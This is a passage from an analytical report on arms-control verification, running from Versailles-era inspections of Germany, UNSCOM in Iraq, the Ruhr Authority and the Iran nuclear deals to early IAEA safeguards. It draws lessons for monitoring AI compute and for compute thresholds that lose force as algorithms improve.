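Other scholars doubt that the trade-off explains as much as Coe and Vaynman claim. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that how governments would verify a deal matters only once they are open to making one. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), shows that states negotiate to gain an advantage as well as to promote stability and disarmament. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. But its rival has to sign too, and may refuse to make its inferiority permanent on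 any terms. Vaynman's later book, summarised in the New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, gives more weight to domestic politics, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make agreement possible.

The model also assumes that the watching state responds to any breach it finds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute critical of arms control, says that Washington is typically reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a cheat expects to keep its concessions after being caught, a higher chance of detection will not deter it. The institute is arguing a political case, but the German inspections of the 1920s support it on this point.

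It is also unclear how many failures the trade-off explains. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending a better inspection method would have prevented.

One proposal is to give monitoring to a neutral body that reports only whether a state has complied. Both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep spies out. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, recommends a related approach in which the two countries develop verification methods through research that both trust. The researchers accept that the methods vary in maturity and need further testing.

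### Who does the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They distinguished inspectors whom the parties send to each other from inspectors who work for an institution, either one the treaty created or one that already existed.

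Institutions supply the inspectors in 47.4% of inspection arrangements in multilateral treaties, compared with 4.9% in bilateral treaties, where the two states can easily inspect each other and almost always do. Hundreds of states would struggle to coordinate mutual inspections, and a state under suspicion finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. Institutions also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that send data continuously, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. This is probably in part because a permanent institution can spread the cost of the equipment over many sites and years.

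The provisions on national technical means are even more lopsided, with all ten clauses against interfering with them and all seven bans on concealment appearing in bilateral treaties. A global AI treaty that protected such monitoring would therefore do something new.

The study came out of a two-day event in April 2026 for about sixty professionals, researchers and students, and its percentages need careful handling. The database contains 99 mechanisms, so the 4.9% for bilateral treaties can represent four cases at most, and the tenfold difference would change considerably if the coders had classified one or two of them differently. Mechanisms in the same treaty are also not independent of each other. Most importantly, the database records only what treaties provide for. Its figures show which arrangements states have preferred, but they are a poor guide to whether inspectors gained access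 or caught anyone, and so cannot show which arrangements worked.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues nevertheless want continuous monitoring of AI compute to trigger inspections automatically, because states have been unwilling to use their right to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. Governments would then not have to accuse one another, but false alarms would become a serious problem. The power detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated gave a false alarm in 1% of five-minute samples. If every alarm at 200 sites led to a visit, false alarms would send inspectors out 576 times a day. Any automatic rule would have to be based on a longer record, which would lose some of the time that continuous monitoring gains.

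### Inspectors in Germany, 1919–1927

States usually bargain over how much access to allow inspectors, but after the First World War the victors did not have to. The Treaty of Versailles, as given in the U.S. Department of State's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, let their Inter-Allied Military Control Commission go anywhere in Germany as often as it thought desirable. Germany had to supply any document the commission considered necessary, provide labour and materials for the demolition work, and pay the inspectors' costs.

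The commission's authority to judge was less secure, because it answered to a committee of Allied officers under the French marshal Ferdinand Foch and, above that, to a conference of ambassadors. The power to respond lay with the Allied governments, which could issue ultimatums or occupy territory. France favoured occupation, while Britain preferred diplomatic pressure and direct talks.

*From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) reports that about 400 officers and 1,000 other staff carried out 33,381 inspections. By the spring of 1922, according to newspaper figures that Tanner cites, Germany had destroyed 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft. A threat to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, had sped up the work in 1921. Later in the decade, a general inspection of more than 2,000 sites found that Germany had complied in 95% of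 cases. The remaining 5% included the survival of the General Staff and the training of irregular forces, so the compliance rate was not a good measure of the danger.

Despite their access, the inspectors never had reliable figures to start from. Germany had demobilised and disposed of weapons before the inspectors began work, and the treaty did not define war material, so officers had to decide for themselves whether a sporting rifle counted. They offered informers up to 2.5% of the value of any hidden arms discovered. In one factory in Saxony, they found 600 hidden gun barrels. A register of AI chips that began after years of unrecorded sales would have a similar gap, and its operators might also end up paying for tips.

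The most serious evasion took place in the Soviet Union, where the commission had no right to go, although it had unlimited access within Germany. The German army arranged with the Soviets to work on tanks at Kazan and poison gas at Saratov, and to train pilots at Lipetsk. Tanner considers this continued development and testing more serious than the illegal training of troops, because it let Germany keep up with new military technology while it was scrapping old weapons. Limits on AI compute would similarly leave developers free to improve their algorithms.

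Political disagreements among the Allies weakened the commission further. After the United States declined to take part, French officers took the places meant for Americans, which gave France four of the nine votes. In 1923 the ambassadors replaced majority voting with unanimity, which gave British officers a veto and slowed inspections. That same year France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. This was the strongest response the Allies made to any German breach, but Germans answered it with passive resistance, which stopped most inspections for almost two years.

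By 1925 Britain and France wanted better relations with Germany, which led to the Locarno agreements that year. Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament in February 1926 that the commission would leave once it had brought its task to "a satisfactory conclusion" (Hansard, 1926). Later that year, German social democrats revealed to the *Manchester Guardian* that the army had produced aircraft, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union. The Allies still agreed within days to withdraw the commission. Foch announced that Germany had fully complied, but Time's *Momentous Transition* called this untrue.

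The Allied inspectors left Germany on 31 January 1927. The League of Nations took over, and its council could order investigations by majority vote, but the military experts who stayed on had no right to inspect sites. They too had gone by 1930, and monitoring lapsed. The commission had detected a great deal, and the Allies knew about the Soviet connection when they withdrew it, but by then they lacked the will to respond. Tanner attributes this partly to how the regime began, since Germans resented the foreign officers in their factories and the Allies had no agreed plan for lasting disarmament.

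### Inspectors in Iraq, 1991–2007

The Security Council established comparable powers over Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. It ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to declare them within fifteen days. It also created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to supervise the disarmament alongside the IAEA. Unlike the Allies in Germany, the Council already had a means of response in its economic sanctions, which would stay in place until Iraq had fully complied, as the Arms Control Association's *Iraq* explains.

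Iraq resisted inspections from the beginning. In June 1991, according to a United Nations chronology, its personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying nuclear equipment, but inspectors later saw that equipment destroyed. *Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed* reports that about 100 experts then supervised the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of chemical agents and 28,000 chemical munitions. In *Disarming Iraq*, Conetta (2003) judged that UNSCOM had dealt with a large quantity of weapons and production equipment but could give only partial reassurance about the rest.

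Iraq hid its biological weapons programme for four years from inspectors of the UN commission UNSCOM, who had extraordinary rights of access. Accounts differ on how the commission uncovered it. The United Nations' *UNSCOM* credits the commission's own investigations with forcing Iraq's first admission on 1 July 1995. Coe and Vaynman credit the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. He defected in August, after the admission, so the inspectors had evidently found something important without him, though his defection led to much fuller disclosures.

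Those rights depended on the Council, whose responses to obstruction weakened. According to a United Nations record, Iraq turned away an inspection team in June 1996, one day after the Council had demanded immediate and unrestricted access. The Washington Institute said the Council responded to such challenges with "diminishing vigor".

Saddam Hussein had a reason to obstruct inspections even after he had no weapons to hide, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on recordings of his meetings, say that he and his officials feared inspectors would reveal how to reach him. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected him, and he slept in the palaces that were large enough to conceal a laboratory. The CIA had in fact penetrated the inspection teams. UNSCOM, which ran them, borrowed most of its inspectors from governments,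 and this lack of independent staff undermined its access.

Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM in October 1998. UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors in December, shortly before American and British air strikes, and they never went back. A year later the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which was more independent. Its staff were UN employees, paid for with a small share of Iraq's oil revenue, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*. But the Council also gave the new commission less access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq Weapons Inspections 1991-1998* describes it as weaker at first, because it could not enter presidential sites or share classified information with intelligence agencies.

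In November 2002, under threat of war, the Council restored full access, and inspections resumed on the 27th. After nearly two months the inspectors had made more than 350 visits, with access that *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (2003) called unfettered. UNMOVIC nevertheless described the disarmament results as "very limited so far" in its report to the end of February 2003 (republished by the Acronym Institute, 2003). The inspectors withdrew in mid-March, days before the American-led invasion.

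American investigators then searched the country and found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996. The inspectors had found no weapons because there were none, but they lacked the authority to make the American government accept that. American officials had taken Iraq's earlier obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A rule that treats refusal as a breach is useful, but the Iraq case shows the danger of inferring from a refusal that a state is hiding something forbidden.

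Coe and Vaynman believe that sufficiently intrusive inspections would have satisfied Washington and prevented the war. They point out that the post-war search settled the question, but that search took place under military occupation, which no agreement with a functioning government would provide. The last months before the invasion also fit their argument poorly, since Iraq had by then opened its sites and the United States invaded anyway. In their defence, Iraq opened the sites late and for only a few months, after a decade of deception. But by 2003, probably no practicable amount of access would have satisfied Washington.

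The Iraq war ended UNMOVIC's inspections, but the body stayed open until 2007. RFE/RL (2003) reported that in December 2003 UNMOVIC was still cataloguing Iraq's weapons programmes and waiting for the Security Council to decide its future.

### Thresholds that lose force

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, and that number meant much the same in 1927 as in 1920. A compute threshold, by contrast, loses force as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a run that once took C FLOP takes only

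C / rᵗ

Suppose a rule applies to training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because models trained with that much compute have a dangerous capability. If the compute needed for that capability falls to a third each year, a developer can produce it with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years. If it falls to a sixth each year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough by then. Both runs are below the threshold, so the developer would not have to report either one.

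The run's physical signs shrink as well. A developer that once needed 100,000 chips for twenty-nine days would need about 11,000 for the same period at the slower rate, drawing about 11 MW. At the faster rate it would need about 2,800 chips and less than 3 MW, a range in which the satellite classifier described earlier missed every site.

These two rates are assumptions, and the true one is very uncertain. Researchers have to infer it by comparing models that differ in size, data and training method, and the answer can depend on which capability they test. A rate that held for small models may not hold for large ones, and a single new technique can produce a sudden jump. After one year, the two assumptions differ by a factor of two. After three years, they differ by a factor of eight, because the compute needed has fallen by a factor of 27 under one and 216 under the other. If a legislature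 wrote a fixed annual reduction into law, that reduction could therefore be far too large or far too small.

Meanwhile, the compute used for the most advanced systems doubles about every six months, according to an estimate Ansari cites, which would be a sixteenfold increase in two years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more of the largest models, while older capabilities become achievable with compute below it. Raising the threshold spares companies that pose little risk but leaves more of those capabilities uncovered. The EU's AI Act allows changes to its threshold but, as Ansari notes, has no formula for making them automatically.

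Lowering the threshold has a drawback too, because it brings in more sites to inspect. If the number of declared sites rose from 200 to 800 while inspectors still visited 40, and two sites were in breach in both cases, the chance of visiting at least one of those two would fall from 36% to 10%. A monitoring body with the authority to revise its threshold would therefore also need the money and staff to inspect more sites.

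## Replacement by a stronger settlement: the Ruhr Authority and the interim Iran deal

The International Authority for the Ruhr is the clearest example of an interim monitoring body that closed because a stronger one took over its work. The United States, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded it in April 1949 to oversee coal and steel in West Germany's main industrial region. It closed in February 1953, when the new European Coal and Steel Community opened a common market for coal. Iran's 2013 interim nuclear deal also led to a stronger agreement, but that agreement began to break down within three years.

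### Coal, steel and the 1949 agreement

In the 1940s coal heated European homes, powered the railways and generated much of the electricity. Steelmakers also needed coke, which is coal baked to drive off its impurities, and reconstruction and rearmament required steel. Czierpka (2019) points out in *The Ruhr's mining industry and its power struggle with the High Authority* that French steelworks depended on particular grades of Ruhr coal. According to CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr*, France wanted to keep the region's resources out of another war and to stop the big German industrial groups from regaining their power.

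France initially proposed international ownership of the mines and steelworks. Britain and the United States refused, and in November 1947 put a German administration in charge of the mines. In March 1948 the Americans agreed to an international authority, provided that it helped the Marshall Plan, their aid programme for Western Europe. The authority gave France a say in how the coal was distributed, but not in who owned the mines.

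Under the *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (US Department of State, 1949), the Authority's main task was to divide the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel between German use and export, which it did by setting minimum amounts for export. Suppose the mines produced 10 million tonnes of coal and the Authority reserved 2 million for export. If output then fell to 9 million, exports would stay at 2 million and German users would bear the whole loss. The Authority had to consider Germany's essential needs when it set the minimum, but it judged those needs itself.

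The Ruhr Authority could also order Germany to end transport charges, prices or tariffs that discriminated against foreign buyers. It could demand regular reports and forecasts, question officials and companies, and examine records and plants. These rights to information and access were substantial, but the Authority depended on the occupation authorities for enforcement, and later would have depended on the German government.

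The arrangement was interim because its founders expected it to change. The agreement would stay in force until a peace settlement with Germany decided its future. It had no expiry date, so it would continue by default, although the three occupying powers could end it after consulting the other founders.

The governing council had fifteen votes: three each for the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and one each for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Most decisions needed eight, and the three occupying powers had nine between them. At first a British officer represented Germany. If he voted with Britain and the United States, the three delegations had nine votes and could outvote France, which had wanted the Authority most. Only the six founders could vote on whether Germany had broken the rules.

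### A small body that Germans resented

The Authority began work in Düsseldorf in September 1949. CVCE judges that its powers and funding were very limited. A separate Military Security Board oversaw German disarmament. Ophüls (1951) writes in *De l'Autorité internationale de la Ruhr au plan Schuman* that the Authority never used its powers over steel production or the protection of foreign-owned property, and used its power over discrimination only cautiously. It did allocate coal, which caused a good deal of bitterness because coal was scarce across Europe.

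Ophüls, a West German official, objected mainly that the scheme was one-sided. The Authority could direct German coal to foreign buyers in a shortage, but those buyers had no duty to take it when coal was plentiful. France could keep its own iron ore. German was not an official language of the Authority, although it was based in Germany and dealt only with German output. Ophüls accepted that neighbours might have to share in an emergency, if the same rule applied to all of them.

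German politicians disagreed about whether Germany should take its seats on the Authority. The opposition feared that joining would amount to a new international commitment and obstruct a European solution. The chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, thought the Authority was justified only as a starting point for a European federation, and he wanted it to cover French, Belgian and Luxembourg industry too. His government agreed to take part in November 1949. Two years later Ophüls concluded that this had been the right decision, because German participation had softened the regime and the Allies never used it to argue that Germany had consented. His verdict is not impartial, since he was defending his own government's policy in its official bulletin while the new treaty still needed parliamentary approval, but joining did not obstruct a European solution in the way the opposition had feared.

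Karl Arnold, who headed the government of the state that contains the Ruhr, proposed a common regime for Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in a radio address on 1 January 1949, before the Authority first met. Experience with the Authority therefore did not produce the idea, though it may have made it more attractive.

### Monnet's plan for two bodies at once

In the spring of 1950, Jean Monnet, the head of French economic planning, worked out the alternative, a common "High Authority" to govern coal and steel in France, Germany and any other country that joined. On 3 May, six days before the foreign minister, Robert Schuman, announced the plan, Monnet wrote in *Problems arising from the establishment of an International High Authority* (1950) that France could not simply abolish the Ruhr controls. The Germans did not yet have international powers of their own, so the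 plan needed British and American consent.

Monnet therefore proposed to run the two systems side by side. The Allies would keep their controls at first, even if non-Germans had to represent Germany on the High Authority and the controls limited what it could do. As the High Authority began to work, it would make those controls ineffective and lead to their abolition. He thought the High Authority was the only replacement the Germans would accept. Schuman's declaration, reprinted by the Robert Schuman Foundation, committed the High Authority to take account of the Ruhr Authority's powers while they remained in force.

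This reassured governments that had only just created the Ruhr Authority. According to Ophüls, the idea of closing it so soon worried them at first, but during the negotiations they came to see that equal rules for all members could not coexist with special rules for one. When France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Coal and Steel Community treaty on 18 April 1951, Schuman also promised Adenauer that France would press for an end to the Ruhr regime. Since Britain and the United States had founded the Ruhr Authority but did not join the Community, closing the Authority required a separate agreement.

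The founders approved a draft in October 1951 but waited to sign it until 25 July 1952, two days after the Community treaty took effect. *Overeenkomst tussen Nederland, België, de Verenigde Staten van Amerika, Frankrijk, Luxemburg* (Tractatenblad, 1953) transferred the Ruhr Authority's work one function at a time. The Ruhr Authority would stop dividing coal only when the High Authority took up its own duties in shortages. It kept its power over discriminatory practices until the common market for coal opened, unless the High Authority decided earlier that it was no longer necessary. Each right to information ended along with the function it served. The High Authority set the dates, so it decided when it was ready to take over. The Ruhr agreement ended on 10 February 1953, the day the common market opened. CVCE says the Authority's activities ended in May 1952, but the treaty record supports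 the later date.

| | Ruhr Authority | High Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Industry covered | Coal, coke and steel from the Ruhr | Coal and steel in all six member states |
| Shortages | Set minimum German exports at any time | Could share out all members' output, but only in a formal shortage and subject to a court |
| Gluts | No power | Could set production quotas if members agreed that there was a crisis |
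| Discrimination | Could order changes to German practices | Applied the same rules to buyers and sellers in every member state |
| Investment, cartels and mergers | No power at first; might inherit some from the occupiers | Could fund or block some investment, forbid cartels and review mergers |
| Response to a breach | Relied on the occupation authorities | Could fine companies and withhold funds |
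| Germany's position | Three votes of fifteen, and none on its own default | The same standing as France |

The High Authority did not take over every Allied control. In talks on 21 May 1951, French officials said that limits on German steelmaking capacity should end, but that the Military Security Board should continue to control how finished steel was used (Foreign Office, 1951). The Allies would also complete their reorganisation of the German coal and steel companies. The Community was therefore stronger as an economic regulator, but it did not do the military monitoring.

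### Why the old regime gave way

West Germany required equality in return for signing the treaty. The UK Cabinet's *Schuman Treaty* (1951), a memorandum by the foreign secretary, reported that France had needed to promise Adenauer that it would seek an end to the Allied controls. It warned that any sign the Allies were still arguing over the controls could cause him trouble in parliament on both left and right. But many Germans did not think the new treaty treated them as equals. The US Department of State (1951) records that the Social Democratic leader, Kurt Schumacher, told American officials in March 1951 that there could be no talk of equality while Germany had to support an overgrown French steel industry. Czierpka argues that Germany would have left the project very early if the Allies had not pressed it to stay. The promise of equality helps to explain why Adenauer wanted the treaty,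 but it does not explain how he overcame the opposition to it.

French leverage was also declining. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg 2007) explains that by 1949 the United States clearly planned to create a sovereign Germany largely free of outside control. France could keep the Ruhr Authority on paper, but the occupiers who enforced its decisions would eventually leave. The British foreign secretary observed in 1951 that the Allied controls were becoming harder to enforce and that Britain kept at least one of them only for France's sake. France therefore traded a power it was likely to lose for one that might last. This seems to best explain why the French government made its offer in 1950, even though the original agreement set no deadline.

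American pressure mattered more at the end than at the beginning. Acheson (1950), the secretary of state, wanted to give France credit for the proposal but thought it too early to approve, partly because it might become a cartel. A year later the Americans fully supported ending the Allied controls, and their high commissioner in Germany, John McCloy, also backed the treaty. The United States had not designed the exchange, but it enabled France to get what it wanted by helping to keep the Germans in the plan.

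France could offer to abolish the Ruhr Authority as part of the bargain, a concession that meant giving up less each year. The Authority also kept coal moving to the importers without a gap in supply during the negotiations. A weak regime can help its successor in these ways even if the two have few rules in common.

### Strong powers, seldom used

The High Authority had far more formal power than the body it replaced, but Alter and Steinberg call the Community "mainly a paper tiger" because governments and companies regularly ignored its rules. They argue that even the opening of the common market was largely symbolic, since no tariffs or quotas were protecting the markets at the time. The real barriers were cheap state loans, exchange rates and national regulations, most of which the High Authority had no power over.

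The High Authority could easily detect breaches of the Community's rules on steel prices, but it could not stop them. Steel companies had to publish their prices and charge them to every customer. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most were not complying, and it allowed them to deviate from their published prices by up to 2.5%. French and Italian producers challenged this concession in the Community's court and won. Meanwhile, the French government kept controlling domestic steel prices in breach of the treaty.

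In 1959 coal was so plentiful that the High Authority asked member states to declare a crisis, which would have activated its strongest powers. Germany, France and Italy refused. The founders had designed the Community for a scarcity that had largely disappeared, partly because cheap American coking coal had become available. France therefore needed guaranteed access to the Ruhr less than it had expected. Governments did let the Community use its powers when they wanted its help, and Alter and Steinberg credit it with helping to manage a later collapse in steel prices.

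Czierpka disputes the general picture of the High Authority as weak. The Ruhr's mining companies had long sold their coal jointly, in what amounted to a cartel, and the High Authority broke up this sales system even though the German government supported the companies. This success was important because the cartel's market power was among the things France had feared, but it does not outweigh the widespread breaches of the price rules.

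### The interim deal with Iran

By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by increasing the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and a bomb typically uses uranium enriched to about 90%. Iran also had almost 200 kg enriched to nearly 20%, and most of the work of reaching bomb grade is done by that level. Sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports by more than half.

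On 24 November 2013 Iran agreed the Joint Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The parties described it as the first of two steps and hoped to begin carrying out a final agreement within a year. The plan took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months and would lapse unless the parties renewed it by mutual consent.

Iran stopped enriching above 5%. It diluted half of its 20% stock and converted the rest into a form that is harder to enrich further. It could continue low-level enrichment but not install more centrifuges, build new enrichment sites or make further progress on a reactor at Arak that might have produced plutonium. IAEA inspectors could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day. They also gained access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges, and to uranium mines and mills. This mattered because a secret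 enrichment plant needs a supply of machines and uranium.

In return, Iran recovered some of its frozen oil revenue in instalments. The six powers also suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and cars, and promised to impose no new nuclear-related sanctions. They left the main oil and banking sanctions in place, so Iran still had a strong reason to want a final agreement.

The negotiators missed their first deadline in July 2014 and extended the plan by four months. In November they extended it again, to the end of June 2015. Iran received $4.2 billion in the first six months, $2.8 billion in the next four and $4.9 billion in the last seven, or $700 million a month. If either side had walked out, Iran would have lost this income and the six powers would have lost the freeze and the daily inspections. Each extension also included some further work on the 20% material, so the programme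 did not stop completely during the delays. The threat of new sanctions from the United States Congress made an open-ended extension less attractive to Iran. The parties agreed the outline of a settlement in April 2015 and, after a few more short extensions, the full text on 14 July.

### What the 2015 agreement added

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action reduced Iran's programme instead of freezing it. For ten years Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. For fifteen years it could not enrich above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before the agreement.

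The IAEA could now follow uranium from the mine onwards for 25 years, and the production of key centrifuge parts for 20. Electronic seals and continuous enrichment monitors supplemented the visits. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, a wider set of inspection rights that the IAEA developed in the 1990s. If Iran refused access to an undeclared site, the dispute could last no more than 24 days: 14 for talks with the agency, seven for a joint commission to decide and three for Iran to comply. Five of the commission's eight members could require access, so the United States, three European governments and the European Union could together outvote Iran, Russia and China.

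The negotiators also designed an unusual default rule. Restoring UN sanctions would normally require a Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Under the Council's resolution of July 2015, a participant could instead report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, a decision the United States, Britain or France could veto. This "snapback" was due to expire in October 2025.

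The interim deal stayed in force until 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the required reductions. The main sanctions were lifted only then, so Iran had to make them before it received the larger reward. A new agreement replaced the interim deal, but the IAEA did the monitoring under both, and its inspectors kept their knowledge of the sites.

### From withdrawal to the return of UN sanctions

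Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, while inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to its main limits. He objected that those limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region. The United States had restored its sanctions by November, and European governments could not make up for the trade Iran lost. Iran waited a year before it began to exceed the limits in stages.

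Monitoring deteriorated more slowly than compliance. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring measures agreed in 2015. It left cameras running for a while but kept the recordings, offering to release them if sanctions ended. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras, and the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Talks on restoring the agreement failed that year. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which by the IAEA's measure was enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

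Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a site at Isfahan. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August, less than two months before their power to do so expired. A resolution to keep the sanctions suspended won only four of the Council's fifteen votes, as did a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay. The sanctions returned on 27 September, but Iran, Russia and China rejected the sanctions' return as invalid.

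Iran later let inspectors into some undamaged sites. But by the end of November 2025 they had not returned to the three sites that the United States had bombed, and the IAEA could not verify where the enriched uranium was. The restored sanctions, like those on North Korea, have no end date and stay in force unless the UN Security Council votes to lift them.

### Two replacements compared

In both cases the stronger agreement offered the party subject to controls something that the interim one had withheld. West Germany gained equal standing, and Iran gained the prospect of normal trade. The negotiators also kept the old arrangement running until the new one was ready, so monitoring did not stop. The Ruhr agreement would have continued by default. The interim Iran deal would have lapsed, but the parties kept extending it because each side was receiving something every month.

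The cases differ most in what happened to the controlled party afterwards. West Germany helped make the Coal and Steel Community's rules, which also bound France. Iran remained under inspection, and the other parties accepted no comparable limits on their own nuclear programmes. Iran's main benefit, sanctions relief, was also easy to take away, because the 2015 agreement was a political commitment that an American president could abandon by announcement. The Coal and Steel Community rested on a fifty-year treaty that six parliaments had approved.

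West Germany and France also had wider reasons to cooperate, including a common fear of the Soviet Union, and both were allies of the United States. Iran and the United States remained adversaries throughout. Treaty design alone therefore does not explain why the European settlement lasted and the 2015 Iran agreement collapsed. Better monitoring does not explain it either, because the IAEA could see far more in Iran after 2015 than the High Authority ever saw of Europe's steel prices.

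## Weak bodies that gained powers: nuclear safeguards and narcotics control

The IAEA could see so much in Iran because its member states had spent decades expanding its inspection rights, which were once very limited. The League of Nations board that began counting the world's legal opium and morphine in the 1920s also started weak and grew stronger. Supporters of a weak first regime for AI hope it will do the same. Neither body was interim under the definition used here, because their founders never called them temporary.

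### The plan for international ownership

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada said they would share basic atomic science only once there were safeguards against its military use. Fischer (2007), who wrote the IAEA's official history, calls this the first public proposal for nuclear safeguards.

The American plan that followed went well beyond inspection. In March 1946, a group of State Department advisers argued that inspectors could never keep up with a country that ran its own enrichment plants and reactors, because the same equipment can be used for both power and bombs. They wanted an international authority to own or manage all the dangerous work, from uranium mining onwards. Any national enrichment plant would then be illegal, so an inspector who found one would not have to prove what it was for.

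Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first and set up controls later, and it insisted on keeping its veto. It was also building its own bomb and was reluctant to let foreigners run its mines. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council could not adopt it over Soviet opposition. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, when there was still no international monitoring.

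### A small beginning, 1957–1968

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, Dwight Eisenhower dropped the idea of international ownership and proposed an agency that would help countries use nuclear energy and check that they did not use its help for military purposes. The agency opened in 1957, eleven years after the Baruch Plan. Its statute, reproduced by the IAEA (2026), provides for safeguards on material and equipment that the agency supplies, and on other nuclear work if the states concerned request them. The statute gave inspectors access at all times to all relevant places, records and people within such projects, but no state had to have one.

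India led the resistance during the negotiations. Its delegate, Homi Bhabha, objected that safeguards would burden poor countries that needed help and leave alone the states that already had weapons. The Soviet Union was also hostile at first. In practice, the agency had very little to inspect, because the United States and other exporters preferred to supply customers directly and check on them under bilateral agreements.

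The agency's board adopted its first general rules for safeguards in January 1961, as document INFCIRC/26. They covered only reactors producing less than 100 MW of heat. That was enough for the research reactors of the time, but a modern power station reactor produces about 3,000 MW. The rules also had no procedures for inspecting plants that extract plutonium from used fuel.

The IAEA gained more work when exporting countries began to transfer their bilateral safeguards to it. Grumm, a former head of IAEA safeguards, recalls that the United States did this slowly from the early 1960s and that most other exporters soon followed. The Soviet Union dropped its opposition in about 1963, partly because it had begun to worry about a West German bomb. The agency's board extended the rules to large reactors in 1964 and rewrote them in 1965 as INFCIRC/66. It added plutonium extraction plants in 1966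 and fuel factories in 1968.

The document's full title, as cited in Cooley's *The Evolution of Safeguards* (2020), describes the system as "provisionally extended in 1966 and 1968". The provisional text still applies to the facilities that India and Pakistan have placed under safeguards. Agreements of this type cover only named plants and materials, so a state can build an identical plant next door and keep inspectors out of it. Grumm notes that the material in the nuclear device India exploded in 1974 had never been under IAEA safeguards.

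### All declared material, from 1971

The Non-Proliferation Treaty made safeguards compulsory for most of the world. Article III, quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept them. A committee of IAEA members wrote the model agreement in less than a year, and the board approved it in 1971, six years after INFCIRC/66. The agreement, IAEA's *INFCIRC/153*, applies safeguards to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, including the plants it builds for itself.

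West Germany, Japan and other countries with growing nuclear industries had wanted less intrusive inspections, because they feared for their commercial secrets and resented a burden that the five recognised nuclear powers would escape. To reassure them, Lyndon Johnson had already offered in 1967 to open American civilian facilities to the agency. These countries also secured a rule that limited inspectors on routine visits to agreed "strategic points" where material could be measured. The agency therefore had narrower access inside each plant than the 1957 statute had allowed, although it covered far more plants than before. Another exception lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for military uses other than explosives, chiefly submarine fuel. No state had used it by 2026, though the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna (2026) referred to talks with the agency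 on such an arrangement.

The main tool of the 1971 system is material accounting, which works like a shop's stocktake. For a given plant and period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 990 kg. It should have 130 kg left. If the closing count finds 124 kg, then 6 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, but some may be stuck in the pipes, and every measurement contains an error.

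Inspectors compare the gap with the amount of material needed for a bomb. Bunn's *International Safeguards* gives the IAEA's "significant quantities" as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also aims to detect a loss in time for governments to react, which for highly enriched uranium means within one month (IAEA 2025).

A large plant can make the first goal unattainable by accounting alone. If the combined measurement error in the example has a standard deviation of 5 kg, and inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds about 8 kg. The 6 kg gap would pass. To have a 95% chance of catching a theft, the theft would have to be at least

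3.3 × 5 kg ≈ 16 kg

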